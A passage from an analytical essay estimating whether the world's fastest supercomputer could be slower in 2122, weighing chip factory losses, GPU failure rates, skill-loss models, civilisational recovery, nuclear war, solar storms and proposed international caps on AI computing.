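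Older factories would limit the fall. On Bloomberg's figures, losing Taiwan would remove 31% of the world's capacity for less advanced chips, and a halt to Chinese exports would remove another 32%, leaving more than a third. Titan, an American machine that became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2012, used graphics chips made with a 28-nanometre process and performed about 2.1 billion operations per joule. A machine with that efficiency and LineShine's power supply would reach 9 × 10^16 FLOPS, or 4% of LineShine's score. A world that lost every leading-edge factory but kept the older ones could still build a supercomputer about as fast as the best of 2016.

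### How quickly machines would fail without replacements

Suppose instead that all chipmaking stopped. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year, then

share still working after t years = (1 − f)^t

Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), provides a measured failure rate. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 58.7% of them from problems with the chips. If each of those problems meant one lost chip, about 10% would fail in a year. Counting only faulty processors, which Meta blamed for 30.1% of the interruptions, and faulty main memory on the chips, which it blamed for 17.2%, lowers the rate to 8%. A middle value of 9% gives

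half left: ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.91 = 7.3 years

1% left: ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.91 = 49 years

Newer data suggest a slower decline. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run on about 32,000 chips with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Faults in the chips and their memory caused 32% of the interruptions. With eight chips in a server, this equals faults in about 3.3% of chips a year.

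Titan's much longer record covers nearly seven years, during which 4,220 of 19,319 graphics chips failed at least once (*SSH-Net*, 2026). That would be 3.5% a year if every chip had run the whole time. The actual rate was somewhat higher because some chips entered service later.

| Chips lost each year | Half left after | 1% left after |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, from the newer training run | 21 years | 137 years |
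| 9%, from Llama 3 | 7 years | 49 years |
| 18%, double the Llama 3 rate | 3.5 years | 23 years |

None of the three sources measured permanent loss. Technicians can often restore a chip to service by restarting it or reseating a connection, so even 3.3% may be too high. Lighter use would also reduce failures, because heat shortens a chip's life. Titan's chips failed more often in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom one, and earlier work had linked failures to how well the chips shed heat. But chips also wear out, and no data centre has run modern ones for 50 years. Pumps, power supplies and network switches would also need spare parts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) estimates that large systems need 5% to 20% more hardware than they use, to cover failures in normal service.

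Owners could also keep one machine going by taking parts from the rest. In December 2025 the world had about 52 times as many AI chips as the largest site. If 9% failed each year, moving the survivors to one place could keep a machine of that size working for about 42 years. A halt in chipmaking would therefore reduce the number of computers first, and the largest one might not shrink for decades. At the same failure rate, hardly any of today's chips would still work by 2122, so a regression could last until then only if people failed to restart even the older factories.

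### How societies lose and regain technologies

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in 2004 of how a shrinking or isolated population can lose skills. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky or find an improvement. In each generation,

average change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill declines if N is below

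e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 7 times β, about 600 learners are enough to maintain the skill. A ratio of 10 requires 12,000 learners and a ratio of 15 requires 1.8 million, so harder skills need far larger groups.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand people seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish, among other things. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied that their simple tools suited their environment. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological evidence doesn't show that population size drives such changes, and they questioned the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found more complex fishing tools on Pacific islands with more people, but similar studies of hunter-gatherers elsewhere found no such link.

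For chips, N would be the number of engineers who can learn from one another, and that number could fall steeply even if the world's population did not. But nobody has measured α and β for chipmaking, and engineers can also learn from drawings, software and working machines. The model gives a reason to expect that a scattered industry would lose skills, but it can't predict how quickly.

Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads, is a closer comparison. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, few records remained and most of the experts had left. The government's auditors reported in 2009 that the problem had cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by at least a year. Engineers discovered that an impurity in the ingredients had been essential, which the original makers hadn't known. Chip factories probably depend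 on similar details that nobody has written down. Still, the United States, which was rich and had a strong motive, recovered the process within a decade.

#### Recovery after a collapse

Luisa Rodriguez examined a much worse case, in which survivors go back to hunting and gathering. She notes that people in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, stopped building seaworthy canoes, and that Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete after the Romans, even though Roman buildings were still standing. (She dates concrete's return to 1824, when Portland cement was patented, but in the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton had already made a cement that set under water.) She thinks books make such losses of skill less likely now. About 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She grants that medicine and science also depend on tacit knowledge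 that books teach poorly.

Her estimate of recovery time starts from history. Farming probably returns quickly, in her view, because people invented it independently in several places, but industrialisation has happened only once. She guesses that it would take 10,000 years on average to happen again, or 90,000 if Britain's industrial revolution was unusually lucky. She then divides by a factor for the advantages survivors would have:

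| Advantage | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, less the resources already used | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic case. From these times and a very low natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, she estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, the chance could be as low as 32%.

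The factor for institutions has the largest effect on the estimate, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative. Without it, recovery would be between about half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time, and the main estimate would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and later warned that parts were probably wrong. She now considers stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for millennia.

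Even in her fastest recovery, people take a century to rebuild an industrial society, and the first industrial revolution began about two centuries before the first microchip. After a collapse that deep, people would almost certainly have no supercomputers in 2122, however good their long-run chances of recovery. Her work is more useful for judging whether the loss would be permanent.

### Nuclear war, solar storms and lost electricity

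Studies of nuclear war concentrate on food. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, then used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects. They found that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people within two years. Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise that high, and a Los Alamos team that simulated the fires from a smaller war found a much weaker effect on the climate.

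These models don't include chip factories. About 3 billion survivors would equal the world's population in 1960, shortly after engineers made the first integrated circuits, so a population of that size wouldn't by itself rule out chipmaking. The greater danger is that bombs or hunger would break up the small groups of chipmaking specialists, most of whom work in a few places in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States, China and Europe.

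A solar storm would threaten the power supply first, by inducing currents in long power lines. One in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. Pete Riley (2012) extrapolated from the frequency of storms of different sizes, and estimated a 12% chance per decade of one as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, the strongest on record. A 2019 study by David Moriña and colleagues estimated the chance at between 0.46% and 1.88% per decade. Over the 96 years to 2122, the first estimate implies a chance of about 70%, and the second 4% to 17%. Such a storm could ruin large transformers, which take years to replace, but engineers and factories would survive, so a pause is much more likely than a regression.

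Losing electricity and industry worldwide for years would be worse. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to relate crop yields to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, and then removed those inputs. In the model, yields fell by roughly a third to a half once stocks ran out. The study does not cover semiconductors, but a society that needed far more farm workers would have fewer people to make chips, and chip factories need steady power and very pure water and chemicals.

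### Agreements to limit computing

Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control want governments to cap computing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that no AI system should use more than 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOPS in operation. Today's largest AI campuses exceed the operating limit about tenfold. Dividing the operating limit by 24.4, as before, gives about 4 × 10^18 FLOPS on Linpack, less than twice LineShine's score. A much stricter draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A campus with a theoretical speed of 10^21 FLOPS could do that much work in 17 minutes. The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100s.

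The main argument for capping computing is that governments could enforce a cap. Advanced chips can be counted, and they come from a few factories, which makes the supply fragile but would help inspectors. Large sites also need so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

The main argument against a fixed cap is that it would restrain AI less and less. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued for ten years, a machine could do what had once required a machine 30,000 times larger. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and developers could try to evade it by spreading training over many small sites. Each government would also have to trust that its rivals were complying, while giving up the benefits of larger systems.

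A cap on AI might not stop the Linpack record from growing, because weather and physics simulations could be exempt. But many supercomputers use the same chips as AI sites, so inspectors would have to check what each machine was used for. Governments would also have to enforce the limits for most of a century to keep the record low in 2122. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force for 56 years. Since it took effect, India and Pakistan, which never joined, have tested bombs, and so has North Korea, after announcing its withdrawal.

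### What probabilities forecasters give

None of these forecasters and researchers gives a probability for the regression itself. The Pro who described it called the chance "non-trivial". Bloomberg Economics rates both a war and a total blockade as low-probability events but gives no number. *Taiwan war timelines* quotes the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author thought 22% was a little high and had bet against it. These are probabilities of an invasion, not of losing the factories, and even losing the factories would more likely cause a pause than a regression.

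Forecasts of wider catastrophes are only indirect evidence about future computing capacity. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median expert gave 20%. Many such disasters would leave enough people and industry to rebuild supercomputers before 2122.

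The 2022 question was void if civilisation collapsed completely, so the low end of its forecasts covers only milder cases. Metaculus' thresholds could still allow a world of 410 million peasant farmers, 5% of a peak population of 8.2 billion. If each produced $800 a year, close to bare subsistence, their total output would be about $330 billion, more than three times the minimum Metaculus set for a developed society. But Metaculus meant to exclude societies that could no longer keep the relevant records. How much probability belongs at the bottom of the range depends partly on whether forecasters followed the thresholds or that intention.
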